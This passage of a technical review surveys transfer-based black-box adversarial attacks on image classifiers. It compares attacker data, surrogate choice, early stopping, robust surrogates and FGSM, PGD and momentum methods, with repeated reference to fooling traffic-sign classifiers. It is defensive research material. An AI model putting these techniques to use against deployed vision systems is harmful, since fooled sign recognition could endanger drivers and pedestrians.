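| 1% | 500 | 79.3% | 75.1% | 76.4% | 19 points |
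| 25% | 12,500 | 59.7% | 55.1% | 64.4% | 37 points |
| 50% | 25,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 53.1% | 53 points |
| 75% | 37,500 | 39.2% | 42.5% | 49.6% | 56 points |
| 100% | 50,000 | 25.9% | 33.4% | 37.4% | 69 points |

These percentages almost certainly leave out images that the target misread before the attack, although Mahmood and colleagues do not say which images the percentages cover. The evidence is their result for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. Such changes barely transfer, and the target still classified about 99% of the attacked images correctly. It could not have done so over the whole test set, because it gets only 92.78% of the clean images right.

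The last column of the table converts the momentum results to accuracy drops on that assumption. With 1% of the data, for example, a success rate of 20.7% becomes a drop of about 19 points.

The attack removes more accuracy as the attacker's share of the training data grows, up to the full set. Raising the share from 1% to 25% lowers the target's accuracy under the momentum attack by about 20 percentage points, and raising it from 25% to 100% lowers it by another 34, even though the first increase multiplies the number of images by 25 and the second only by four. The small difference between 50% and 75% may be chance. Mahmood and colleagues report one result for each share, and their figures look like counts out of 1,000 images, which would mean a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

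Attackers who start with more images also make more queries. Mahmood and colleagues ran four rounds of their version of the algorithm, which is enough to label eight times as many images as the attacker started with. If every attacker ran four rounds, the one with 500 images made 4,000 queries and the one with 50,000 made 400,000. The table therefore shows the combined effect of more images and more queries. Mahmood and colleagues did not test whether an attacker with 500 images could make up for the missing images by running more rounds.

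The amount of data the attacker needs also depends on the dataset. Mahmood and colleagues repeated the test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, with an ε of 0.1. The momentum attack left the target with 47.5% accuracy when the attacker had 1% of the data and 13.5% when they had 25%. More data lowered accuracy only slightly further, to between 10.7% and 11.4%. FGSM did less damage when the attacker had more data, with the target's accuracy rising from 10.8% when they had a quarter of the data to 23.4% when they had all of it.

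Papernot and colleagues' smallest GTSRB attack and Mahmood and colleagues' smallest CIFAR-10 attack both started from 500 images. The GTSRB attack fooled its target on more than 64% of the images, and the CIFAR-10 attack on about 21 to 25%, depending on the method. The GTSRB attack probably used a larger perturbation, made about eight times as many queries and faced a simpler target, so the difference does not show that traffic signs require less data.

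### Labels from the dataset or from the target

Mahmood and colleagues also tested an attacker who had all 50,000 training images with their original labels but could not query the target. Under the momentum attack from a surrogate trained on this data, the target's accuracy was 38.4%. It was 25.9% when the attacker had the same images and could also query the target.

These two figures probably cover different images. In the test without queries, the Carlini–Wagner attack left accuracy at 92.3%, just under the clean accuracy, which suggests that Mahmood and colleagues counted the whole test set this time. The attack removed 54 percentage points of accuracy without queries and about 69 with them. The attacker with all the data but no queries therefore reduced accuracy about as much as the one with half the data and queries.

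The source of the labels explains only part of the 15-point difference, because the querying attacker also trained on synthetic images, which made their final training set eight times as large. The target's labels for the original images probably helped very little, because a network like this usually classifies nearly all of its own training images correctly, so its labels for them would be almost the same as the dataset's. Most of the benefit must then have come from the synthetic images, either because the target labelled them or because there were more images to train on.

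The same problem affects a comparison on Fashion-MNIST. With the full training data and the momentum attack, the target kept 35.1% accuracy when the attacker could not query it and 11.1% when they could. The published version of *Beware the Black-Box* presents a similar comparison as evidence that the attack adapts to its target. That is plausible, but here too only the querying attacker had synthetic images. A fairer test would give both attackers the same synthetic images, with the target's labels for one attacker and the original images' dataset labels for the other.

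Jalwana and colleagues, working with ImageNet, chose their queries to find the target's class boundaries. They altered a photograph until the target assigned it to a different class, then repeatedly halved the size of the alteration to find two similar images on either side of the boundary. Training surrogates on 10,000 such images per class raised the average fooling rate by 5.1 points over the same attack without queries. A cruder method that blended pairs of photographs raised it by only about 3.5 points, even with 100,000 images per class.

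The target's answers are also more useful if they include probabilities. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 studies that copied image classifiers by querying them. Every study that compared the two kinds of answer got better surrogates with probabilities than with labels alone. An operator can make copying harder by returning only labels, but the GTSRB attack worked under that restriction.

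### Images that the target did not train on

The surrogate's training data can overlap with the target's to different degrees. Mahmood and colleagues' attackers used the target's training images. Papernot and colleagues' GTSRB attacker used different images from the same recordings, with the same camera and classes. An attacker who collects their own pictures has neither the target's training images nor others from the same recordings.

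Papernot and colleagues tested such an attacker on MNIST, using 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad as the starting set instead of 150 MNIST test images. After six rounds, the surrogate's accuracy was 67.00%, compared with 81.20% when it started from MNIST images. At an ε of 0.3, the target misclassified 78.72% of the images altered using the drawn-digit surrogate and 84.24% of those altered using the MNIST one. Part of this small loss may come from having 50 fewer starting images. The target's labels probably helped make up for the difference in handwriting, so we can't infer from this result how an attacker without queries would do.

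Jalwana and colleagues used ImageNet to test attackers who could not query the target. They collected about two million pictures from Flickr and Google and trained surrogates on about 1,000 images from each of up to 25 classes. They trained another network to generate perturbations that fooled these surrogates, then tested the perturbations on standard ImageNet classifiers. For comparison, they repeated the attack with surrogates trained on the same data as the target. The table gives the accuracy drops for their three largest experiments.

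| Surrogates used together | Separately collected images | Target's training data |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.9 points | 57.8 points |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.1 points | 67.5 points |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58.1 points | 71.9 points |

Sharing the target's data added 4 to 14 points to the drop in accuracy. The overlap in images may account for only part of that, because the surrogates in the last column also had all 1,000 of the target's classes, and the number of classes affected the drop too. With separately collected images and the three networks in the first row, the drop grew from 33.6 points with two classes to 40.3 with 14 and 53.9 with the largest set. With the networks in the last row, it fell slightly between 14 classes and the largest set, from 61.0 to 58.1 points. For ImageNet at least, an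 attacker can cause most of the drop without any of the target's training images.

On CIFAR-10, Oliynyk and colleagues compared surrogates trained on CIFAR-10, on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes, and on generated images. They labelled each surrogate's training images by querying the target between 1,000 and 45,000 times. Attackers did better when their images were more complex than the target's training data and worse when they were simpler. The study measured the surrogates' accuracy and their agreement with the target, but not whether adversarial examples transferred. These results are only a rough guide to the damage an attack would do, because accuracy predicted transfer poorly in the work of Papernot and colleagues.

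### Attackers with no images at all

Attackers who have no suitable images must make their own. They can train a second network, a generator, to produce query images from random noise while the surrogate learns from the target's outputs. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* tested two such methods, DaST and DFME, on CIFAR-10. Each had 150,000 queries and received probabilities as well as labels, but untargeted attacks succeeded on only 8% to 13% of images for DaST and 15% to 20% for DFME. If these rates cover all test images, some of the successes are images the target misclassifies even without an attack.

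These low figures come from a study that proposes a competing method, so DaST and DFME may do better under settings chosen by their own developers. But training a surrogate on artificial data is still difficult. Papernot and colleagues' surrogates learned nothing from random noise, and a generator that starts from noise must first learn what the target's classes look like. Oliynyk and colleagues note that attacks with artificial data usually take millions of queries.

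Pictures from a ready-made image generator work much better. The success rates of 68.79% to 99.32% in the 2025 study came from surrogates first trained on such pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues also generated 50,000 images with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and trained surrogates on 45,000 of them. These surrogates performed about as well as those from earlier attacks that used no real data, but needed only about a hundredth of the queries.

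Researchers' term for these attacks, "data-free", is misleading because the attacker uses a public image generator already trained on an enormous number of photographs, including cars, dogs and road signs. To generate images for the surrogate, the attacker only needs the names of the target's classes. Lacking images is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for everyday objects, though the attacker in these experiments still needs thousands of queries.

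### What is missing for traffic signs

There is much less evidence for traffic signs than for CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues tried two sizes of starting set, and Kingery and Bunting used one large set without queries. Neither experiment shows how the damage grows as the attacker's data increases from a few signs to a full training set. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a survey of attacks that copy classifiers, lists at least seven studies that used GTSRB, so other researchers have trained suitable surrogates. But those studies may not have measured transfer, and surrogate accuracy is a poor substitute for it.

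The source of the images is probably the more important gap. In both GTSRB experiments, the surrogate's images came from the same ten hours of video as the target's. An attacker can easily get pictures of German signs by downloading GTSRB, but the classifier in a commercial car was probably trained on private recordings from other cameras and countries. Attacks made with a surrogate trained only on GTSRB might remove considerably less accuracy from such a classifier, or nearly as much, since signs of one type look alike everywhere in a country.

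A suitable experiment would split GTSRB by physical sign. The official training set has images of about 1,307 signs, so the target could train on half of the signs and the attackers could have 1%, 10% or all of the other half. Each attacker would train three surrogates: one with the dataset's labels, one with the target's labels for the same images, and one with synthetic images added to the second set. Comparing the first two would show how much the source of the labels matters, and comparing the last two would show how much the synthetic images add. Repeating the test with surrogates trained on images of signs taken with a different camera would measure how much attackers gain from using the same recordings as the target.

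## Which surrogate network transfers best, and why

Attackers with the same training images can produce very different attacks, depending on which surrogate network they train and how they train it. On CIFAR-10, stopping the surrogate's training early lowered one target's accuracy under attack from 16% to 2%, while using the target's own architecture often made almost no difference.

### Gradient alignment

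Suppose an attacker computes a perturbation δ on the surrogate and adds it to an image. If δ is small, the straight-line approximation behind FGSM also gives its effect on the target:

change in the target's loss ≈ δ · ∇L_target

The dot means multiplying each pixel's change by the matching entry of the target's gradient and adding the results. The surrogate matters only because the attacker uses it to choose δ.

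Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out the result for an attacker who limits the length of the perturbation, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, to ε. This attacker moves the image a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, which raises the target's loss by about

ε · R · ‖∇L_target‖

Here ‖∇L_target‖ is the length of the target's gradient, and R measures how well the two gradients align:

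R = (∇L_surrogate · ∇L_target) / (‖∇L_surrogate‖ · ‖∇L_target‖)

R is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the angle is more than 90 degrees. An attacker with the target's weights has an R of 1, so R is also the transferred attack's effect on the loss as a share of the white-box attack's effect.

Suppose an image has only four pixel values and the target's gradient is (4, −2, 2, 1), which has length 5. A surrogate with the gradient (1, −1, 1, −1), of length 2, gives a sum of 4 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 7 and an R of 7/10, or 0.7. At an ε of 0.1, the transferred attack raises the target's loss by 0.35, compared with 0.5 for a white-box attack. A second surrogate has the gradient (−1, −1, 1, 1). Both surrogates have one wrong sign, but the second has it on the pixel to which the target is most sensitive, so its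 R is only 0.1 and its attack raises the loss by 0.05.

FGSM limits the change to each pixel separately, so the calculation differs slightly. At an ε of 0.1 per pixel, the better surrogate raises the loss by 0.7 out of a possible 0.9 (78%), and the worse one raises it by 0.1 (11%).

On real images, an attack from even a modestly aligned surrogate does a lot of damage. A surrogate with an R of 0.2 loses four fifths of the white-box effect, but its attack still moves the loss about 11 times as far as random noise of the same length, because two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

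Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST and on Android malware, but not on CIFAR-10. For the digits, they trained surrogates and targets of several kinds on separate sets of 5,900 images. The more closely a surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to the white-box one. An attacker can't measure R directly, because doing so requires the target's gradient.

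The attacker cannot control the other factor in the formula, the length of the target's gradient. If the target is very sensitive, even adversarial examples from a poorly matched surrogate can fool it. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, computed adversarial digits on a convolutional network and tried them on 100 other networks of the same design and on 100 random forests, which classify by the votes of many decision trees. The average digit fooled 8% of the networks but 74% of the forests. Forests have no gradient, but they can be extremely sensitive to small changes in input. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that told 8s from 9s partly by checking whether one pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

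The formula describes a single small step, and most attacks take many. The loss of a complicated surrogate can have peaks that exist only in that network and would move if the attacker retrained it on other images from the same source. Climbing one of these peaks gains the attack nothing on the target. Demontis and colleagues measured this by training each surrogate on ten different samples of data and calculating how much its loss varied. Surrogates with more variable losses transferred worse. On average, the best surrogates were simple ones trained with a strong penalty on large weights, even when they had only a fifth of the data.

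### Shared fragile features

Alignment does not explain why two separately trained networks have similar gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks learn the same patterns from the data, including patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse.

Here, a feature f is any number computed from an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker alters every image, within the allowed limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features.

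To show that non-robust features predict the class, Ilyas and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For each training image, they picked another class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and used that class as the new label. An altered cat image might be labelled "ship". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on the unaltered test set.

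| Training set | Accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% |

A network that learned nothing would score 10%. The last row is the more striking result, although its accuracy is lower. In that version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned to classify by visible shapes would have misread nearly the whole test set. The 43.7% accuracy must come from the perturbations, which therefore contain information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that visible features may account for a little of the accuracy in the random version.

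Ilyas and colleagues have less evidence on transfer itself. They used a ResNet-50 to make a training set of the last kind and trained five architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from this set were also the ones the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after normal training. Five architectures is a small sample, and Ilyas and colleagues don't rule out other causes of adversarial examples. However, their account also explains why Goodfellow and colleagues' two models so often made the same mistake. If a perturbation adds the fragile features of a particular class, other networks that use those features should choose that class too.

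On this account, the fragile features come from the dataset rather than from any one network, so a surrogate trained on traffic signs photographed with a different camera may learn partly different features. The lack of tests with such surrogates on GTSRB is therefore a serious gap.

### Matching the architecture

If networks learn their fragile features from the data, an attacker should not need to know the target's architecture. Results on CIFAR-10 mostly support this, at least among convolutional networks. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained a ResNet18 surrogate and attacked five separately trained targets, including another ResNet18. The table shows their results for the momentum attack at an ε of 0.05, or about 13/255. The clean accuracies are estimates based on the relative losses they report.

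| Target | Clean accuracy, approximate | Under attack, fully trained surrogate | Under attack, surrogate stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| SENet18 | 94% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 96% | 15.9% | 2.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 26.6% | 5.6% |

With the fully trained ResNet18 surrogate, the attack removed about 79 points of accuracy from the ResNet18 target and about 80 from DenseNet121, a difference within sampling error. Only GoogLeNet lost noticeably less, about 68 points. ResNet18 was the strongest of the five surrogates that Miller and Vosoughi trained, so these figures show what an attacker can achieve with a well-chosen surrogate.

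Vision transformers differ more from convolutional networks. They cut the image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters across the image. The best measurements of transfer between the two families come from ImageNet. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) attacked eight target architectures from four surrogate architectures at an ε of 16/255, using both ordinary networks and networks trained to resist attacks.

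Among the attack-resistant networks, the targets kept 9.0% accuracy on average when the surrogate and target were both convolutional, and 12.0% in the one pair where both were transformers. The average over all 32 pairs was 13.2%. If these are plain averages, the ten pairs that mixed the families must have averaged about 22%. That is around 13 points higher than for two convolutional networks, so a mismatch of family weakens the attack but does not stop it. The difference is probably larger with a standard method, because Awad and colleagues used an attack designed to work across both families and report that PGD does not transfer between them in the same way.

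Networks from the same architecture family as the target can make unusually good surrogates. In the same experiments, attacks on ordinary networks transferred well from a small DenseNet, EfficientNet or vision transformer to a larger one of the same type.

### Random initialisation

Katzir and Elovici measured how much the random starting weights matter, using 102 VGG-19 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images. Two served as surrogates and 100 as targets. They used each surrogate to compute 100 adversarial versions of each of 100 test images, with identical attack settings, and checked whether matching examples from the two surrogates fooled the same targets.

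The two surrogates gave the same outcome in 80% of cases, but in most of those cases both failed. When Katzir and Elovici excluded the examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%. Together, these figures imply that both surrogates failed in more than 70% of the comparisons, so the average success rate must have been below 30%. It was 36% in Katzir and Elovici's earlier run, which used a different VGG-19 surrogate and a different sample of 100 images.

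Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker can't predict whether a particular image will fool a particular target, even if the attacker knows the target's architecture and training data. They consider transfer nearly useless to an attacker who gets only one attempt and would face serious consequences for failing.

Their attack makes transfer look less predictable than it often is. It searches along the surrogate's class boundary, so its examples end up barely across it, and a small shift of the boundary in another network is enough to make them fail. Szegedy and colleagues also found that their smallest perturbations barely transferred until they scaled them up. Whether an individual example succeeds matters a great deal to someone who wants to alter one particular stop sign, but it matters less for measuring how much accuracy a target loses over thousands of images, because the luck of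 single images largely averages out.

Some of the unpredictability comes from the image rather than the surrogate. In the earlier CIFAR-10 run, the success rates of different perturbations of the same image had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.45 across all images. An attacker who can choose among several signs could therefore test each on their own networks and pick the sign that fools most of them, though Katzir and Elovici warn that such tests poorly predict results on an unknown target.

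### Stopping the training early

How long the surrogate has been trained matters much more than its architecture, as the last column of the table above shows. Miller and Vosoughi saved versions of their surrogates during 90 passes over the training data and computed attacks on them. Attacks between two ResNet18s worked best with surrogates from roughly the 20th to the 40th pass. The fully trained version, which had the lowest loss on unseen images, came after the 80th pass.

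When the momentum attack used the best surrogate from partway through training, every target's accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing. This early-stopped surrogate also did more damage to GoogLeNet, the least similar target, than the fully trained one did to another ResNet18. Its advantage was even larger with small gradient steps and no momentum, where switching from the fully trained surrogate to the early-stopped one cut the ResNet18 target's accuracy from 22.4% to 2.2%.

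A surrogate stopped early is by definition a worse classifier than the finished network, which fits Papernot and colleagues' finding that a surrogate's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well its attacks transfer. Miller and Vosoughi use two measurements to explain why stopping early improves transfer. The similarity between the surrogate's and the target's gradients rises sharply after about the 30th training pass and in many cases stays high. The curvature of the surrogate's loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes, is lowest around the best stopping point for every design except MobileNetV2. Further training thus increases the curvature without bringing the gradients much closer to the target's.

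A statistical model based on these two quantities, adjusted for each surrogate's design, accounted for 68% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Momentum provided a further check because it helps an attack escape local peaks, and so should help most where there are many. Across the saved versions of each surrogate, the benefit of momentum correlated with curvature at 0.86 on average.

An attacker can choose when to stop training a surrogate without access to the target. For all but one of the attack methods, the same saved version of a surrogate worked best against every target, so the attacker can train a few other networks and test which version fools them most. Stopping early also worked on ImageNet, but less consistently. With a DenseNet121 surrogate, it cut a ResNet18 target's accuracy under attack from 17.1% to 5.3%, but with a MobileNetV2 surrogate it didn't help.

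Other training choices affect transfer for similar reasons. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small selection of ImageNet classes, using four common techniques for improving accuracy, including blending pairs of training images and cutting patches out of them. All four made transfer worse because they made the surrogate's gradients less similar to the target's. An attacker who downloads the most accurate classifier available may therefore be choosing a poor surrogate.

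Zhang and colleagues got better results by combining two other techniques. The first penalises sensitivity to small pixel changes, which smooths the surrogate's loss. The second, sharpness-aware minimisation, searches for weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly. It did the most to bring the surrogate's gradients closer to those of other networks.

### Training a surrogate expressly for transfer

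All these surrogates started out as classifiers. Qin, Xiong and colleagues, in *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, instead trained a network for the sole purpose of producing attacks that transfer. The attacker first needs one or more ordinary classifiers, called source models, and then repeats three steps:

1. Attack the meta-surrogate with several gradient steps to get adversarial images.
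2. Give these images to the source models and add up their losses.
3. Adjust the meta-surrogate's weights in the direction that raises this total.

In symbols, the training looks for the weights θ that maximise

the average over the training images of Σᵢ L(Fᵢ(A(M_θ, x, y)), y)

where M_θ is the meta-surrogate, A(M_θ, x, y) is the adversarial image computed on it from the image x with label y, and Fᵢ is the i-th source model. Nothing in this goal rewards the meta-surrogate for classifying images correctly.

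Standard PGD doesn't work for training in step 3 because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Changing the weights slightly doesn't change the sign, so the training algorithm gets no information about how to adjust them. Qin and colleagues therefore trained with a smooth substitute for the sign function and switched back to standard PGD for the attack.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used eight source models and a 13-layer ResNet as the meta-surrogate. At an ε of 15/255, PGD on the meta-surrogate fooled five undefended targets, whose designs were not among the source models, on 91% to 98% of the images they had classified correctly, with an average of 94%. The momentum attack on all eight source models at once averaged 79%, so training a meta-surrogate with the same models added 15 percentage points. The meta-surrogate's design also mattered, since a DenseNet version averaged only 89%.

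Early stopping achieved something similar with far less work. Miller and Vosoughi's single ResNet18 removed 94% to 98% of the targets' clean accuracy at a slightly smaller ε. The targets were different, so the figures don't show which method is stronger, but early stopping is a good first choice for an attacker who can train only one network.

### The dispute over robust surrogates

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples to make it resist them. This smooths the classifier's loss, which should make it a better surrogate, but it also makes the classifier rely less on fragile features, so its attacks should transfer less well to an ordinary target that depends on those features. Experiments have found both effects.

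In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates against increasingly large perturbations and used them to attack ordinary targets. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, success rates rose with slight adversarial training and fell again with strong training. Stronger training kept making the surrogate smoother, but it also made its gradients less similar to the target's, and this loss eventually outweighed the gain in smoothness. The result qualifies the advice from Demontis and colleagues to prefer smooth, simple surrogates, because making a surrogate smoother through adversarial training can eventually make its attacks transfer less well.

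*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also found that attacks transfer better from robust surrogates than from ordinary ones, using ResNet50s trained on CIFAR-10 to different degrees of robustness. It attributes this to robust features being more universal, so that attacks on them work against more networks. Awad and colleagues reach the same view using ImageNet, and warn that if many developers adopt adversarial training, the robust networks they publish will give attackers better surrogates.

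The largest study, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026), suggests the opposite for ordinary targets. It tested nine attacks against 12 undefended and 66 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, and included a similar test on ImageNet. The table compares its averages with those of Awad and colleagues. The defended surrogate in the first two columns is the one that ranked in the middle for robustness.

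| Target's accuracy under attack | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended target, undefended surrogate | 22.6% | 42.6% | 32.9% |
| Undefended target, defended surrogate | 73.2% | 67.6% | 26.6% |
| Defended target, undefended surrogate | 85.2% | 70.0% | 48.1% |
| Defended target, defended surrogate | 78.7% | 67.4% | 13.2% |

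Defended surrogates do more damage than ordinary ones against defended targets in all three columns. On CIFAR-10, using a defended surrogate raised the average accuracy drop from 2.5 to 9 points. Results for undefended targets conflict. Fenaux and colleagues found that a defended surrogate cut the average drop on CIFAR-10 from 71 to 21 points, while Awad and colleagues found that defended surrogates did slightly more damage than ordinary ones.

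The degree of robustness and the size of the attack can probably explain this disagreement, but the dataset can't, because the two studies disagree on ImageNet as well. Awad and colleagues trained their networks against perturbations of only 2/255 and attacked at 16/255, eight times as much. Their robust networks mostly had a clean accuracy in the sixties, and a white-box PGD attack at just 5/255 reduced it to between about 3% and 13%. These surrogates were therefore only slightly robust, and Zhang and colleagues also found that slightly robust surrogates helped.

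The defended classifiers in the other study come from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks classifiers by how well they withstand attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues used the same attack sizes. Attacks of that size have little effect on a surrogate built to resist them, so the images they produce are likely to be weak against any target.

One attack in the study, LGV, supports this reading. It continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it. With the same mid-ranked defended surrogate, LGV removed 86 points of accuracy from undefended CIFAR-10 targets, while the other eight attacks each removed at most 24. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training reduces the surrogate's robustness.

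The results conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest. Against ordinary targets, slight robustness in the surrogate seems to help and strong robustness to hurt, while either seems to help against defended targets. This could be tested directly by training surrogates of one design to several levels of robustness and using them to attack the same targets at several values of ε. Varying ε would also show whether strongly robust surrogates help against ordinary targets when ε is larger.

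Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether more robust surrogates transfer better among defended classifiers. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by robustness, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as surrogates against the other defended classifiers. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack, and they conclude that the surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor. Ten surrogates are too few to support that conclusion, because a correlation across ten points must exceed about 0.63 in size to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The test also doesn't address the claim about slight robustness, since it included no ordinary classifiers as targets.

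On average on CIFAR-10, an undefended surrogate removes 71 points of accuracy from an undefended target and 2.5 from a defended one. The mid-ranked defended surrogate removes 21 and 9 points, respectively. For an attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended, the undefended surrogate therefore gives the larger expected drop unless they are at least 89% sure that it is.

### Choosing surrogates for a test

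A tester can't try every possible surrogate against a classifier, so Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose a way to choose a few. They compare networks by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks respond internally to the same images. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. Cox and Bunzel recommend using more than two surrogates, preferably five or more, including at least one that scores about 0.55 or more against the target and at least one that scores about 0.35 or less. The tester then uses regression to estimate the overall risk from the results.

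The mix includes similar surrogates because they probably share many of the target's weaknesses, and dissimilar ones because they may reveal others. Cox and Bunzel offer no experiments showing that this mix finds more weaknesses than a random selection of the same size. Their thresholds are also near the ends of the usual range, so a tester may have to train many networks to find a few that qualify.

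CKA compares networks' internal responses, not their gradients, and it may miss differences in training that matter more than architecture. Attacks made on two ResNet18 surrogates reduced the accuracy of Miller and Vosoughi's ResNet18 target to 15.6% and 2.2%, respectively. A careful tester would therefore include a surrogate whose training was stopped early and a slightly robust one, whatever their CKA scores, and a strongly robust one if the target has a defence. Applying this advice to traffic-sign classifiers is an extrapolation, because none of these surrogate comparisons used traffic signs.

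## How the perturbation is computed, from one surrogate or many

FGSM computes the perturbation in one step along the surrogate's gradient. Taking many small steps fools the surrogate more reliably but often does no better against the target, because the later steps exploit features of the surrogate that other networks don't share. Newer methods counter this by averaging over steps, over altered copies of the image, or over several surrogates. One fixed pattern computed from 64 surrogates removed nearly 90% of the clean accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, though the targets were not the small, specially trained classifiers of the earlier experiments.

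### Many small steps

Iterated FGSM repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps. Clipping moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Recomputing the gradient at each step lets the attack account for curvature in the surrogate's loss, whereas FGSM relies on a linear approximation at the original image. PGD uses the same update rule but usually starts from a random point within ε of the image, so repeated runs can reach different local maxima of the loss.

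The extra steps strengthen the attack when the attacker has the target's weights. With a surrogate, they can weaken it, because the perturbation may overfit by raising the loss in ways specific to that network. FGSM takes only one step, so it overfits little. When Mahmood and colleagues varied how much of CIFAR-10 the attacker had, FGSM was more effective than PGD at every amount.

The momentum method keeps a running total m of past gradients, which starts at zero, and steps in the direction of the total:

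mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁))

The term ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it gives every step equal weight, however steep the loss is at that point. μ sets how much of the old total carries over to the next step. The method reduces to iterated FGSM when μ is 0, and keeps the whole old total when μ is 1, a common choice.

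Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 3, −1 and −1 over three steps. Iterated FGSM uses only the signs, so it moves the value up once and down twice. The momentum method with μ = 1 uses the sign of the running total, which is 3, then 2, then 1, so it moves the value up all three times. A strong early gradient therefore outweighs small local reversals, which are more likely to be specific to the surrogate.

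Momentum reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran most attacks for 200 steps but stopped the momentum method after 10 because its untargeted attacks get worse with more steps.

### Transforming the image at every step

Another family of methods keeps the same update rule but changes the image before computing each gradient. The attacker replaces ∇L(xₜ) with the gradient of L(T(xₜ)), where T is usually a random transformation drawn afresh at every step. Zheng and colleagues compare versions that resize and pad the image, shift it, scale its pixel values, blend in a picture of another class, or transform different regions differently.

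A network responds to a slightly shifted image much as a slightly different network would respond to the original, so an attacker who transforms the image gets some of the benefit of several surrogates while training only one. A change that works only when a certain pixel lines up with a certain filter in the surrogate will raise the loss at some steps and not at others, so it contributes little to the attack. Changes that work under most transformations are more likely to work on another network too.

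The transformation has to preserve the class, so mirroring can be used on an image of a cat but not on a "turn left" sign, which would become a "turn right" sign.

### Six methods against one CIFAR-10 target

Mahmood and colleagues compared six methods under the same conditions. The target was again the CIFAR-10 ResNet with a clean accuracy of 92.78%, and ε was still 0.05. The attacker had the full training set with its original labels but could not query the target. The surrogate was a small network with four convolutional layers.

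| Method | Target's accuracy, untargeted attack | Accuracy drop | Success rate, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44.3% | 48.5 points | 9.8% |
| Iterated FGSM | 45.3% | 47.5 points | 8.3% |
| PGD | 45.5% | 47.3 points | 7.6% |
| Momentum | 38.4% | 54.4 points | 14.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.3% | 0.5 points | 1.6% |
| Elastic-net | 91.9% | 0.9 points | 1.6% |

The last column is 100% minus the figure Mahmood and colleagues report for targeted attacks. They probably count an attack as failed whenever the model gives any answer other than the chosen class, which would explain why their figure reaches 98.4% for a target model that classifies only 92.78% of clean images correctly.

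FGSM, iterated FGSM and PGD are within 1.2 points of each other, and each figure probably has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the extra steps gave no detectable benefit here. Momentum removed about 6 points more accuracy than FGSM, which is probably a real difference.

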